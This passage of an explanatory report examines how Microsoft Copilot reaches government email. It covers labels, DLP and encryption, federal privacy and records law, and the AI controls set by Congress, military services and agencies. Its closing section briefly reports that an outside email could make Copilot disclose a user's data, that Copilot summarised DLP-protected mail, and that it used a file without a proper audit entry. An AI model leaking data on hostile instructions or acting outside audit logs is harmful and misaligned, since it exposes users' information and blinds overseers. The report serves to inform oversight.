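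These records can help an agency discover that an employee used Copilot to look into a colleague's medical leave, but they can't stop the employee from reading the answer. Microsoft released them for GCC and DoD together with label support, so their availability in GCC High is just as uncertain.

### One email under four settings

The people in this example are invented. In June 2026, Ruth Vance, an investigator in a personnel office, emails a supervisor, Tom Keller, about a complaint that his employee Ana Bell falsified her time sheets. A week later, Keller asks Copilot, "What should I cover in my meeting with Ana Bell?" Keller can open the email under all four settings.

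| Setting | What Keller's Copilot can do with the email |
|---|---|
| No label | Find it, use its text and cite it |
| Label only | The same, but Copilot shows the label |
| Label with encryption | The same if Keller has VIEW and EXTRACT; with VIEW only, give a link but no summary |
| DLP exclusion for the label | Possibly cite it, but not use its text, whatever rights Keller has |

With no label, Copilot might suggest that Keller raise the time sheets, even though he had asked about a routine meeting. If he had it turn the answer into an agenda and sent that to Bell without reading it closely, he would reveal the investigation to her.

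With only the label, he could make the same mistake. If he had Copilot draft the agenda in Word, the agenda might inherit the label, which would give him a chance to notice.

**With encryption**, the result depends on how the agency set up the label. If its administrators accepted Microsoft's default level, Keller has the EXTRACT right and Copilot can use the allegation as before. If Vance's label applies "Do Not Forward", Copilot gives Keller a link at most. Vance's Copilot could still summarise the copy in her Sent folder, because she encrypted it.

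If the DLP exclusion applies to both people and works as documented, neither person's Copilot should use the text. The link might still show Keller the subject line. He could also copy the allegation into a prompt, and a DLP rule that looks for Social Security numbers wouldn't stop him unless the text contained one.

If Vance had sent the email in December 2024, it would be too old for the DLP exclusion to cover, but encryption without the EXTRACT right would still cover it. For messages like this, an agency would do best to use both controls and give the email a neutral subject line.

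### Can an administrator exclude the mailbox but keep files?

Microsoft lets administrators exclude SharePoint sites from the semantic index, but its documentation doesn't describe a way to exclude mailboxes. An administrator can therefore hide files from Copilot and leave mail available, but has no documented setting for the reverse.

Several settings limit Copilot, but none of these removes only its access to mail. Removing Copilot from Outlook through the service plan also removes it from Word and Excel, but leaves the chat that searches work data, which is in a separate plan. Blocking Copilot in Integrated Apps removes it from the Copilot app, Teams and Outlook together. Employees can turn off Work IQ for themselves, but that cuts off Copilot's access to all their work data. In Chris Menard Training's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat's New Look*, the trainer turned it off and asked for a coworker's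 latest emails, and Copilot answered that it had no access to his inbox. Microsoft's *Change to Copilot Settings in Outlook* (2025) describes another personal setting, which hides buttons such as "Summarize this email" in Outlook. Hiding these buttons wouldn't stop the Copilot app from searching mail.

An agency could get closer with DLP by putting one label on all the mail its employees send and another on files, then excluding only the mail label. The exclusion still wouldn't cover calendar invitations or anything sent before 2025. Mail from outside wouldn't carry the agency's label, and Copilot can't read other organisations' labels.

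Microsoft is testing a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that would stop Copilot from processing external email. Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) describes a test on a message from Google about payments. The message stayed in the inbox, but Copilot couldn't find it, even to cite it. The rule also applied to mail that had arrived before the administrator turned it on. It counts mail from an organisation's other Microsoft 365 tenants as external, so if a department's bureaus have separate tenants, Copilot would also be unable to use the messages they send one another.

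The data loss prevention (DLP) rule for external emails is still in preview. Microsoft's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026) now schedules general release for June 2027, instead of January as previously planned, and lists only the worldwide service. Until the rule reaches the government clouds, an agency there that can't accept Copilot searching an employee's mailbox has to withhold her licence and block Copilot Chat in Outlook, which also means giving up Copilot's search of her files.

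## What do privacy, monitoring and records rules say about an assistant reading government mail?

Federal law has no general ban on AI assistants reading government mail. Most of the rules that apply predate such assistants, and several depend on why a person wants the information. Copilot checks permissions and policies but not the user's reason for asking, so it can give an employee information she has no lawful reason to see.

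### The Defense Department's consent banner

People who log on to a Defense Department computer have to click "OK" on a notice about monitoring. The Department of Defense (2008) set the wording in a memo, which also put matching text in the agreements that users sign. Users accept four main conditions:

- The government "routinely intercepts and monitors communications" on the system.
- It may inspect and seize stored data at any time.
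- It may use or disclose communications and data for any purpose that it has authorised.
- Passwords and access controls protect the government's interests, not the user's privacy.

The purposes of monitoring include but are not limited to testing the network for weaknesses, protecting communications, running and defending the network, and investigating staff misconduct, crime and foreign intelligence threats.

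The memo was a temporary policy. An archived version, the Department of Defense's *DTM 08-060*, gives its final expiry date as March 2013. The department then incorporated the memo into its main cybersecurity instruction, DoDI 8500.01. The *DoW Cybersecurity Policy Chart* (2025) from CSIAC, a Pentagon information centre, still lists that instruction, and a Defense Logistics Agency log-on page uses the 2008 wording.

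The banner has an exception for privileged communications with a user's own lawyer, psychotherapist or member of the clergy, and with their assistants. The government may still capture these messages, and staff who run or defend the network may handle them. But clicking "OK" does not give investigators consent to search or use the content in a misconduct, criminal or counterintelligence case.

Under the user agreement, users should take reasonable steps to identify privileged messages. A privileged message stays privileged if the user forgets to do this, but labeling an ordinary message "privileged" doesn't make it so. The Department of Defense urges users to get legal advice before they rely on a privilege on its systems.

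All of this concerns the government's power to monitor its users, not which employee's AI assistant may summarise which message. Suppose a sergeant emails her lawyer from her work account about a disciplinary charge. If investigators search her mailbox, the exception applies. But if she has given an office clerk delegate access, his Copilot might summarise the lawyer's reply while he is looking for something else. The message could still be privileged, but the banner has no rule against the summary.

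A lawyer for the department might answer that "any authorised purpose" is broad enough to include processing by AI. That would make it hard for the sergeant to object that her mail was private. Someone would still have to authorise the use, and other rules limit that authorisation. People outside the department who write to its staff have never clicked the banner.

Civilian agencies have their own notices. EPA, for example, has users accept terms under which information in its Microsoft 365 tenant is not private and may be shared and monitored.

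### The Privacy Act and the need to know

The Privacy Act of 1974 limits what federal agencies may do with information about people. The Act, codified in *Title 5* of the U.S. Code, defines a "record" as any information about an individual, such as medical, financial or employment history, that an agency maintains with the person's name or another identifier. It protects only U.S. citizens and permanent residents.

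Most of the Privacy Act's duties apply only to a "system of records", which is a group of records "from which information is retrieved by the name of the individual" or by a number or symbol assigned to that person. *Privacy Act Overview*, a training presentation (Holzerland, 2023), explains that coverage therefore depends on how the agency finds the information as well as on what the information is. A file of accommodation requests that a personnel office looks up by employee name is probably in a system of records, but the same facts in an email about a site visit may not be.

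An agency with a system of records must describe it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and give at least 30 days' notice of any new use. It must protect the records with suitable safeguards and generally let people see their records and ask for corrections. It needs a person's written consent to disclose their record, unless one of 13 exceptions applies.

The first exception covers the agency's own officers and employees "who have a need for the record in the performance of their duties". This is narrower than permission to open a file. Maria Ortiz, the invented programme officer from the earlier example, needed to know whether Daniel Reed was free in March but not about his workplace accommodation, even though the personnel office had left its site open to her. If the spreadsheet belonged to a system of records, Copilot's answer could have led to a disclosure that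 the Act doesn't allow, although Copilot had followed its view-permission rule.

Reed would also have trouble finding out, because agencies don't have to list disclosures to their own staff under the need-to-know exception. They must keep a list of most other disclosures for at least five years and usually show it to the person concerned.

It is harder to argue that the Privacy Act covers the email chain about Reed's treatment. According to *Privacy Act*, a summary from the Administrative Conference of the United States, the Act doesn't apply to information from an independent source, even if a system of records contains the same information. So even if Reed's personnel file contains the same facts, the Act wouldn't necessarily protect the forwarded email.

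### Could searching mail by name create a system of records?

Employees can now type a colleague's name into Copilot and get a summary of what the agency's mail contains about that person. If they do this regularly, one could argue that the agency is retrieving information by name, which makes its mail a system of records. The agency would then have to give everyone mentioned in the mail the notice, access and correction rights that apply to such a system.

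Outlook users could search their mail for a colleague's name years before Copilot, and that ability didn't generally lead agencies to treat all their mail as a system of records.

The leading case, *Henke v. United States Department of Commerce*, concerned a much simpler database. Wanda Henke co-owned an earthquake engineering company that applied three times for a federal technology grant without success. She asked under the Privacy Act for the reviewers' written comments. The programme filed its paper records by proposal number, but staff could have typed her name into a database of contacts, found the numbers and pulled the files. The lower court held that this capability was enough to create a system of records.

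The federal appeals court in Washington disagreed. Judge Wald (1996), in *Henke v. United States Department of Commerce*, pointed to the words "is retrieved". Other bills before Congress at the time would have covered records that "may be retrieved" by name, but Congress passed the narrower wording. An agency therefore has a system of records only if it actually retrieves information by name. The grant programme had presented evidence that it didn't.

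*Henke* supports the reply only in part. It establishes that the ability to search by name isn't enough, but it also makes the agency's actual practice important. Copilot may change that practice by making such searches easier. An agency would also find it harder to argue that its staff don't search by name if its Copilot logs showed that they do.

Wald declined to set a "magic number" of searches that would turn a group of records into a system. She said courts should look at the agency's function, its reason for gathering the information, and its retrieval practice and policies. Under that test, staff in a programme office who occasionally ask an assistant about colleagues probably don't create a system of records. A personnel office is more likely to create one if it builds an agent on its leave mailbox and uses it every day to answer questions about named employees. For an agency that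 gathers information to investigate people, Wald thought even a few searches by name might be enough. An agency also can't avoid the Act just by not acknowledging that it has a system.

The test also fits AI search poorly. Suppose a manager asks Copilot, "Who in my office has asked for a reduced schedule?" The answer could list five people and their medical reasons, but the manager didn't search for anyone by name. Read literally, the definition doesn't cover this search, even though it exposes more people than a question about Reed would.

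Courts also disagree about what counts as a record in the first place. In its overview of the case law, the Department of Justice describes three approaches:

- Three appeals courts accept almost any information linked to a person's identifier. One of them counted an out-of-date home address.
- Two require information that reflects some quality or characteristic of the person.
- Two, including the court that decided *Henke*, require information that is "about" the person but need not describe a characteristic.

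In one case under the last approach, a labour agency's case-tracking system contained staff initials or identifying numbers. Managers could use the data to infer how well an examiner performed, but the court ruled that this didn't make the files records about the examiners. Copilot can make similar inferences from scattered project files, so it might reveal something about a person from material that the Act doesn't cover. In 2012, a federal court in Nevada went further and treated emails that revealed information about the plaintiff as only the method of disclosure, not as records.

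Official positions are incomplete. In one assessment, EPA says that searching for colleagues by name in Microsoft 365 is "incidental to collaboration" and does not count as retrieving a Privacy Act record. But EPA also answers "Yes" to the question on its own form about whether users retrieve information by personal identifier. The assessment doesn't mention Copilot.

The Department of the Interior (2026) does address Copilot in its *Privacy Impact Assessment* for Office 365, and acknowledges that users may retrieve records by name, keyword or prompt history, among other means. The main existing public notice it cites covers accounts and system access. The department says this doesn't settle whether other uses of AI are covered, and requires a separate review of each such use. Neither agency cites a court decision or government-wide guidance on whether AI searches of mail create a system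 of records.

The Act also bars agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, such as free speech and religion. It makes exceptions for records that a statute or the person expressly authorises, and for authorised law enforcement. If a supervisor asked Copilot to summarise what her staff had written about a political protest, the saved answer might be such a record. In a case that the Department of Justice cites, an appeals court held that merely collecting such a record breaks the rule.

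### When an agency must assess privacy risks

Section 208 of the E-Government Act of 2002 requires an agency to conduct a privacy impact assessment when it develops or buys technology that handles information about identifiable people. Agencies update these assessments when a system changes. EPA requires a new one every year, after a significant modification, or when the privacy risk increases.

The Department of the Interior classed adding Copilot and Copilot Studio as a significant modification of a system it had run for years. That is a sensible reading of the requirement, because employees get a new way to search the agency's mail, even though the mail itself stays the same. The department also promises an update whenever the system's AI capabilities change significantly.

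Keeping such a promise takes some work. When Copilot Chat gains access to unlicensed users' inboxes, for example, the agency has to revise its own paperwork, because Microsoft won't. An assessment records the risks that officials recognised and the steps they said they would take, but it doesn't close an overshared site or remove a message from a mailbox.

### What the White House memoranda require

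The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has issued three relevant memoranda since April 2025. The broadest, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), directs agencies to adopt AI and improve public services while keeping strong safeguards for privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. An appendix gives detailed instructions that agencies must follow.

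A companion memo, M-25-22, covers buying AI responsibly and at reasonable cost, according to the OECD's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2026). An agency buying Copilot licences would look to the memo for purchasing rules.

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, adds conditions for large language models. According to Kraus in Lawfare, agencies had to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026, apply the guidance to new orders, and change existing contracts where practicable. Users must have a way to report answers that break the memo's principles. These conditions mainly concern the quality of a model's answers, so a model could meet them and still summarise a message that the user had no need to read.

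M-26-04 exempts national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to follow it there too. Some unclassified military systems count as national security systems, so the Pentagon may not have to follow the memo for every assistant it uses.

### CUI and "lawful government purpose"

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) has its own access test, set by the federal regulation 32 CFR Part 2002. Agencies should share CUI when doing so furthers a "lawful government purpose", meaning any activity that the government authorises or recognises as within its legal authority. This does not apply if a law or an authorised restriction on the document forbids sharing. For example, an agency may mark a document for federal employees only, which keeps it from contractors even if they are working on the same project.

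The test is looser than the Privacy Act's need to know, because it requires that access serve an authorised activity, while the Privacy Act requires that the employee's duties call for the particular record. Access to a document may have to meet both tests. Ortiz would probably fail both if she opened Reed's accommodation request out of curiosity, but she might pass both if she were helping the personnel office plan his schedule.

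Copilot applies neither test. An agency can approximate them with narrow permissions, sensitivity labels and DLP policies, but those depend on someone marking the document correctly. A "CUI" marking at the top of a page doesn't block Copilot unless an administrator has connected it to a control.

The National Archives oversees the controlled unclassified information (CUI) programme across the government. Its *AI Compliance Plan* (2025) bars the agency's own staff from using CUI or personal information with its approved assistant. The CUI regulation doesn't require every agency to do this.

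### Prompts and answers as federal records

The Federal Records Act requires agencies to keep adequate evidence of their decisions and activities. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (21 August 2026), using an AI tool doesn't by itself create a federal record. Whether the material becomes a record depends largely on what employees do with it afterwards.

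A prompt is likely to be a record if an agency system saves it and someone circulates it or uses it for official business, not just for personal convenience. An answer that the agency saves and uses is also likely to be a record. Research results that nobody acts on are likely not records. In one of the National Archives' examples, an employee asks an AI tool some early questions for a white paper, then changes its subject and never uses the answers. Her questions and the answers are likely not records, even though she had left the tool's history switched on.

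Logs can also become federal records, depending on how they are used. An agency may log everything employees do with an AI tool without creating a federal record. But if its security staff extract one employee's log to investigate her, that log becomes a record and belongs in the case file.

Copilot already saves prompts and answers in the user's mailbox, so whether they are federal records usually depends on whether anyone used them. The exchange about Reed probably isn't a record if Ortiz just reads the answer and closes the window, but it probably is one if she forwards it to her manager to explain why she chose someone else for the site visit.

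Agencies may destroy federal records only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved. If an agency needs an AI record for less than 180 days and the record has no legal or financial use, the agency can destroy it once it is no longer needed. It can also destroy a record used only to create another, once the other exists. An email that Copilot drafted follows the same schedule as any other email.

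The U.S. Army (2025) had issued broader instructions a year earlier. They made the owners of AI systems responsible for capturing and managing both the records those systems generate and users' interactions with them, including prompts. The Army also warned that people could use the same tools to get around records, privacy and disclosure rules "on a large scale".

### Freedom-of-information requests

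The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request agency records, subject to exemptions, but it defines records differently from the Federal Records Act. Under a 1989 Supreme Court decision, *Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts*, FOIA covers material that an agency created or obtained and that it controls when it receives the request. A saved prompt may meet that test even if the agency had no duty to keep it, although courts sometimes exclude material that an employee made only for her own use.

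Someone who suspects that a supervisor used Copilot to look into her medical leave could therefore request the supervisor's prompts. The agency might withhold some of the text under exemptions for internal deliberations or personal privacy, the same two that the grant programme used against Henke. The Privacy Act has an exception for releases that FOIA requires, so it wouldn't prevent them.

Agencies can also use AI to answer such requests. The National Archives suggests that an agency may decide to keep the search prompts in the case file, because it might later have to explain the search in a sworn declaration. The exact wording of a prompt could matter if a requester complained that the agency had missed a message.

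| Rule | Whom it binds | What it limits | Does software enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department consent banner | Users of the department's systems; investigators, for privileged messages | Users' claims to privacy; investigators' use of privileged content | The log-on screen requires a click; people must apply the privilege exception |
| Privacy Act, disclosure | Federal agencies | Disclosure from systems of records, including to staff who don't need the record | Partly; permissions can narrow access, but Copilot doesn't check need |
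| Privacy Act, notice and access | Federal agencies with systems of records | Undisclosed systems and new uses | No |
| Privacy impact assessment | Federal agencies | Buying or changing systems without assessing the privacy risks | No |
| OMB's AI memoranda | Federal agencies; M-26-04 exempts national security systems | How agencies adopt, govern and buy AI | No |
| CUI regulation | Agencies and others authorised to handle CUI | Access without a lawful government purpose | Only if administrators link markings to labels, permissions or DLP |
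| Federal Records Act | Federal agencies and their staff | Destroying records without an approved schedule | Partly; retention settings can keep text, but people decide what is a record |
| FOIA | Federal agencies | Withholding requested records without an exemption | No; search tools find material, and people decide what to release |

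## Which controls have agencies actually imposed?

The U.S. Senate has the clearest known limit on an assistant's access to official mail. Its staff may use Copilot Chat, ChatGPT and Gemini, but Senate rules bar all three from independently searching email, Teams chats or shared folders. The House of Representatives banned Copilot in 2024 but later arranged up to 6,000 licences for a version that can draw on a user's mail.

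The known rules from the military services and civilian agencies mostly cover what staff may type or upload and who has to approve a tool. These rules suit Copilot less well than a chatbot that receives only what its user supplies, because an employee can obey a ban on entering personal information and still ask a question that leads Copilot to fetch such information from her mailbox.

### The military services

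Microsoft has sold licensed Copilot in the DoD cloud since August 2025, but this doesn't show which services bought it or what they let it search. The most detailed service rules come from the Marine Corps and cover GenAI.mil.

In its January 2026 message, the U.S. Marine Corps allowed all Marines, civilian staff and contractors to use the portal on government-issued equipment. They may enter CUI but not personal information, health information or anything classified. These rules are awkward to combine because the official CUI registry includes categories for personal information. A Marine may upload a maintenance report marked "CUI" but not a leave roster with the same marking, so she has to read the document before deciding.

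The message doesn't mention Copilot, and the same ban would hardly work for it, because ordinary mail is full of personal details and users can't inspect what Copilot's search has found before it goes to the model. To get a similar result, administrators would need labels or data loss prevention (DLP) policies that keep personnel mail out of Copilot's answers.

Marine Corps commands also need approval from the Deputy Commandant for Information, who oversees generative AI across the Corps, before they develop, buy or field a separate AI capability. A unit that wanted to write a program to send its mail to GenAI.mil's models would probably need this approval. Marines may still use AI systems other than GenAI.mil if those systems meet government requirements.

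Two older U.S. Marine Corps messages, both from February 2025, apply more generally. *Communicating the Release of USMC Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence* announced that the service would evaluate and monitor the use of AI tools under its ordinary policies for government information systems. Eleven days later the Corps issued *Proper Safeguarding of CUI Within Microsoft 365 (M365)*, so it was already concerned about how its people handled CUI in Microsoft 365 six months before Copilot reached the DoD cloud.

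All active-duty Marines and reservists must also complete a Basic AI course by the end of 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps mandates ‘Basic AI’ training course for all troops* (2026). The course may help them judge what to upload, but it doesn't change what Copilot can open.

The Army issued broader guidance in June 2024. It told commands to weigh the benefits of generative AI against its risks, use recognised risk assessment methods, and identify the developers, system owners and users who would have to reduce the remaining risk (U.S. Army, 2024). People using AI tools on commercial networks also needed approval from the Army's chief information officer before they used government data to create or retrain a model.

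An Army office could fully comply with the approval rule on training data and still let Copilot search years of a soldier's mail, because Microsoft doesn't train the model on that mail.

The Navy does its everyday work in Flank Speed, which MeriTalk describes as the Navy's Impact Level 5 version of Azure and Microsoft 365. In a 2023 message, the Navy reminded Flank Speed users that they were responsible for protecting personal data and controlled unclassified information (CUI) there. ExecutiveGov reported that the Navy's digital programme office has since begun adding sensitivity labels, which let users control who has access to their files.

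These labels could also limit Copilot if the Navy sets them up to withhold the right to copy text. But ExecutiveGov didn't connect them with Copilot, and a label protects a file only if someone applies it. A sailor preparing a briefing has little reason to label the old spreadsheets in her team's folder.

In early 2025, the Navy also began a trial of its own chatbot, DON GPT, which a spokesperson told MeriTalk was only for internal use. The chatbot runs inside Flank Speed, the same environment as the Navy's mail, but it would still need permission to read any of the mail.

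### Federal civilian agencies

Of the civilian agencies' privacy assessments, the Department of the Interior's addresses Copilot most directly. It provides for a separate review of AI uses that the existing public notice doesn't cover. Reviewers could use this to stop a new agent before anyone runs it, but not to stop a licensed employee from asking Copilot about a colleague.

HHS's assessment doesn't make clear how much data its Copilot can reach, and EPA's doesn't mention Copilot. EPA may not have deployed it, or may have left it out of the assessment.

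The National Archives is stricter than the Marine Corps because it keeps both controlled unclassified information (CUI) and personal information out of its approved assistant. Both agencies' rules are easiest to follow when employees choose each document themselves.

Under a 2025 agreement with the General Services Administration, Microsoft offered the licensed version of Copilot at no added cost for up to 12 months to agencies on the G5 plan, its top government package at the time. Cost had limited how many employees got licences, though nobody designed it as a security measure. An agency could now give Copilot to everyone on the plan before its site owners had reviewed who could open their files. The offer doesn't show how many agencies did so, and those that did would have to start paying or take the licences back when the free period ended.

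### State governments in GCC

State agencies also use GCC, and two states handled the arrival of Copilot Chat in opposite ways. The California Department of Technology warned departments in its *Tech Alert* (2025) that Microsoft would turn on Copilot Chat for all of them on 15 April 2025. It would stay on unless a department's IT team turned it off. The state asked departments to review the tool and tell staff how to use it safely.

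In Washington State, WaTech kept Copilot Chat off by default in the tenant that state agencies share, and hid its icons to avoid confusing staff. It asked each agency to consider whether the tool suited its needs, and employees could use it only after their agency decided to allow it. California departments, by contrast, had to opt out to keep their employees from using it.

North Carolina's technology department, NCDIT, required selected users to complete Copilot training before joining a pilot of the licensed product, which it recommended running until 30 June 2025. Each agency's chief information officer had to request the licences, and the agency's security and privacy contacts had to know the schedule. These steps gave people who understood an agency's data a chance to object before the agency started using Copilot. They controlled who got Copilot and when, but did not limit which messages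 it could search.

### The House bans Copilot, then buys it

In June 2023, the House banned the free version of ChatGPT and allowed staff limited use of the paid one. In March 2024, Catherine Szpindor, the House's chief administrative officer, told congressional offices that Microsoft Copilot was "unauthorized for House use", according to Axios' *Congress bans staff use of Microsoft's AI Copilot* (2024). Her guidance cited "the threat of leaking House data to non-House approved cloud services".

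Szpindor's office enforced the ban by removing Copilot from all House Windows devices and blocking it there. The ban covered only the commercial version. Within days, she told staff that the House planned to review the version Microsoft was preparing for government customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Gets Path to Return Copilot to US House Staffers*. Her concern was that data would leave the House's approved systems, not that Copilot might show one employee's mail to another.

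The House was working on its general AI rules at the same time. In 2024, the Committee on House Administration met privately with House officers, outside experts and about 150 chiefs of staff, and the meeting led to the first AI guidance for Capitol Hill. According to POPVOX Foundation's *Next Steps on New AI Rules*, House rules language called for "appropriate guardrails" from HITPOL 8, a House policy with principles for AI, and encouraged the House to explore AI for administrative work and to develop tools for drafting and comparing bills.

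In September 2025, the House reversed the ban. Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025) reported that staff could connect the new tool, "M365 Copilot", to their email and OneDrive files. The House would offer up to 6,000 licences for a year, with a limited number for each office. Technical staff had been testing the tool since June. Early adopters and leadership staff were to follow in September, in a stage lasting through November.

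It was somewhat unclear which product the House had bought. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in a speech that 6,000 staffers would get "Microsoft Copilot chat", which sounds like the free tool. But FedScoop's *House staffers will have access to Microsoft Copilot this fall* (2025) also cited a message from the chief administrative officer about Microsoft's "M365 product", including Outlook and OneDrive. The limited number of licences also suggests the M365 product, since Copilot Chat comes with eligible Microsoft 365 plans. Licensed House staff can therefore probably search their mail with Copilot, unless the House has disabled that feature without announcing it.

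House offices could sign up for Copilot from January 2026, and Microsoft began training staff in February. By August, roughly half the licences were in use and officials had extended the deal, according to The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). Officials thought Copilot was a more secure way to keep congressional work inside a single system. They had banned the commercial version to keep House data out of unapproved clouds, and bought the later version partly for the same reason.

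#### The rule on constituent information

Current House guidance forbids staff from entering constituent information or other sensitive material into a chatbot. Staff may use a chatbot to draft a reply to a constituent if they leave out the constituent's identity. The guidance also forbids them from using AI for deepfakes, personnel decisions or finalising legislation.

It is hard to see how the rule about constituents works with an assistant that searches mail. Suppose a House caseworker with a Copilot license has an email from a veteran about his disability claim, and asks Copilot why claims at one regional office are taking so long. The caseworker hasn't typed anything about a constituent, but Copilot could find the veteran's email and give the model his name and diagnosis along with the question.

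The House could prevent this by keeping constituent mail in a separate system that Copilot can't search, or by labelling it and using a data loss prevention (DLP) policy to exclude it. Without such a control, Marsh could follow the rule as the Post describes it and still have Copilot process the information the rule is meant to protect. The House hasn't published its settings.

The Post reported one restriction built into Copilot itself. Copilot refuses to write criticism of political parties, politicians or political groups. The restriction does not affect which messages it can read.

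#### Enforcement in House offices

A House office that wants Copilot is supposed to have its own written AI policy. Staffers who break the House's rules could lose access to AI tools, lose their jobs, or face fines or prison. But nobody the Post interviewed knew of a case in which the House or Senate had formally disciplined anyone for such a violation. The House mostly relies on staff to report their colleagues or themselves, and most of those interviewed said they didn't know the rules.

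In *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch’s Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Wilson (2026) similarly told a House subcommittee that staff in her training sessions felt unsure what the rules permitted. Wilson works for the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that helps Congress use technology. The House had an AI Center of Excellence, but it had operated without its own staff or funding.

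Some staff used AI tools outside the approved systems. A Republican aide told the Post that he had exported his phone contacts and years of text messages to a personal Claude account, which used them to build a database of his dealings with reporters. He wasn't sure what the rules allowed. A former senior staffer described an office that subscribed to ChatGPT and Claude and let everyone use them however they liked, which he called "a free-for-all". House administrators can limit Copilot's access to mail in their own tenant, but those limits don't apply to messages that an aide copies into a personal account.

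Wilson argued that delays in security reviews were part of the problem and that they "do not make the House more secure". The House puts every new tool through the same process regardless of risk. Approval can take more than a year, and some requests never get a formal answer.

Wilson had an interest in the outcome, since her organisation was asking for $500,000 to speed up the reviews, along with money for two other projects. A slow review can protect data by keeping a risky tool out while officials examine it, but it protects very little if staff meanwhile use the tool through personal accounts. Wilson proposed faster approval for low-risk tools and a full review for those that need sensitive data about members or constituents. An assistant that searches a whole mailbox would presumably get the full review.

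### The Senate keeps assistants out of mail

In 2023, the Senate allowed ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing chat only for research and evaluation, or with non-sensitive data. In October 2025, it adopted a framework with one tier for tools that handle non-sensitive data and another for tools that handle official Senate data. It first approved tools for official data in March 2026, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*.

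In a one-page memo, the Senate sergeant at arms, who runs the chamber's computer systems, announced the approval of Gemini, ChatGPT and Copilot for official use. The New York Times first reported on the memo in *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*, and 404 Media published the text in *Here’s the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use*. All Senate employees could use Copilot Chat immediately, and each would also get a free licence for either Gemini or ChatGPT.

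According to the memo, Copilot Chat had no access to Senate data unless staff shared it in a prompt. The tool "does not search internal drives, shared folders, email, Teams chats" or other Senate resources on its own. A Senate caseworker who wanted help with a veteran's email would have to paste in the text or attach it, and could remove the veteran's name first.

The memo's description is slightly too simple even for the free product. The memo told staff they might find Copilot Chat beside their documents in Word and Excel, and Microsoft lets the tool use whatever is open there. A staffer could therefore share a document just by asking a question while it was open.

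It also described the product as it worked in March. NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026), published in September, quoted firmer wording from the sergeant at arms, which said that platforms "cannot independently access" email, Teams chats or shared folders.

Microsoft has since begun letting Copilot Chat search unlicensed users' inboxes in government clouds. If this feature reaches the Senate and stays on, the memo's assurance will be wrong, and the sergeant at arms will have to block Copilot in Outlook to enforce the rule.

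The sergeant at arms also hasn't authorised more advanced agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code and Cowork, which can carry out tasks with varying levels of access to a computer's files. (Anthropic's Cowork is separate from Microsoft's Copilot Cowork.) A Senate staffer told NPR that officials were examining advanced tools for specific uses but gave no date for a decision.

Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, called security "often a pretext" for slow adoption and pointed out that large companies use these tools with sensitive customer data. Daniel Schuman of the American Governance Institute, a think tank, said tools that might send data elsewhere posed a significant risk to Congress, though he also blamed Congress's incentives for holding it back. A spokesperson for the Senate committee that oversees the sergeant at arms defended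 the policies as a way to protect the chamber's "constitutionally protected data".

Kovacevich's comparison is inconclusive because a company can decide how much risk to take with its customers' data and bear the consequences of its mistakes, but people who write to a senator about a medical or immigration problem can't easily go to someone else. His point about lawmakers' experience is stronger, since senators are writing rules for agents that many of them have never used. The Senate could address both concerns by testing agents on made-up mail.

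Individual senators can add their own rules. Senator Elissa Slotkin's office requires AI training, forbids staff to upload personal information about constituents or the senator, and makes unannounced spot checks, The Washington Post reported. The spot checks let her office find violations that no one has disclosed.

Neither chamber publishes a list of approved tools or the standards for approving them. Wilson told FedScoop that this makes it hard to hold the chambers to account or compare them with executive agencies. So most of what the public knows about their limits on mail comes from leaked memos and interviews.

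### The documented controls compared

In the table, "not published" means that Congress has kept the policy or settings private. "Not stated" means only that the answer isn't in that row's sources, so the institution may have given it elsewhere.

| Body | Date | Users | Mail, chats and files | Controls imposed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House, commercial Copilot | March 2024 | None | None | Removed from Windows devices and blocked | Axios |
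| House, licensed Copilot | September 2025 to August 2026 | Up to 6,000 licences; about half in use | Can connect to email and OneDrive; exact settings not published | No constituent information; each office needs a policy | Axios; The Washington Post |
| Senate, Copilot Chat | March to September 2026 | All employees | Only what users share | No independent access to mail, chats or shared folders; no advanced agents | 404 Media; NPR |
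| Marine Corps, GenAI.mil | January 2026 | All Marines, civilian staff and contractors | Uploaded files; no mailbox connection listed | CUI allowed; no personal, health or classified information | U.S. Marine Corps |
| Army, generative AI tools | June 2024 | Not stated | Not stated | Risk assessment; approval before training models on government data through commercial networks | U.S. Army |
| Navy, Flank Speed | Not stated | Flank Speed users | Labels cover files; Copilot's access not stated | Sensitivity labels | ExecutiveGov |
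| Interior, Copilot | 2026 | Not stated | Users may retrieve records by name or keyword | Separate review of AI uses outside the existing notice | Interior's privacy assessment |
| HHS, Copilot | 2025 | Not stated | Documents users supply; wider access unclear | Not stated | HHS's privacy assessment |
| National Archives, approved assistant | 2025 | Agency staff | Not stated | No CUI or personal information | The agency's AI compliance plan |
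| California, Copilot Chat | April 2025 | State departments in GCC | Not stated | On by default; departments can turn it off | California Department of Technology |
| Washington State, Copilot Chat | Not stated | Agencies in the shared tenant | Only what users enter | Off by default; icons hidden | WaTech |
| North Carolina, licensed Copilot | Pilots to June 2025 | Selected staff | Not stated | Training first; chief information officers request licences | NCDIT |

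## Where have the access limits failed?

Federal employees have left sensitive files open to colleagues who had no reason to see them. Copilot has also had faults that weakened the controls agencies rely on. In early 2026, it summarised labelled mail that data loss prevention (DLP) policies should have kept from it. In 2025, researchers showed that an email from a stranger could make Copilot disclose a user's data, and that Copilot could use a file without leaving a proper entry in the audit log.

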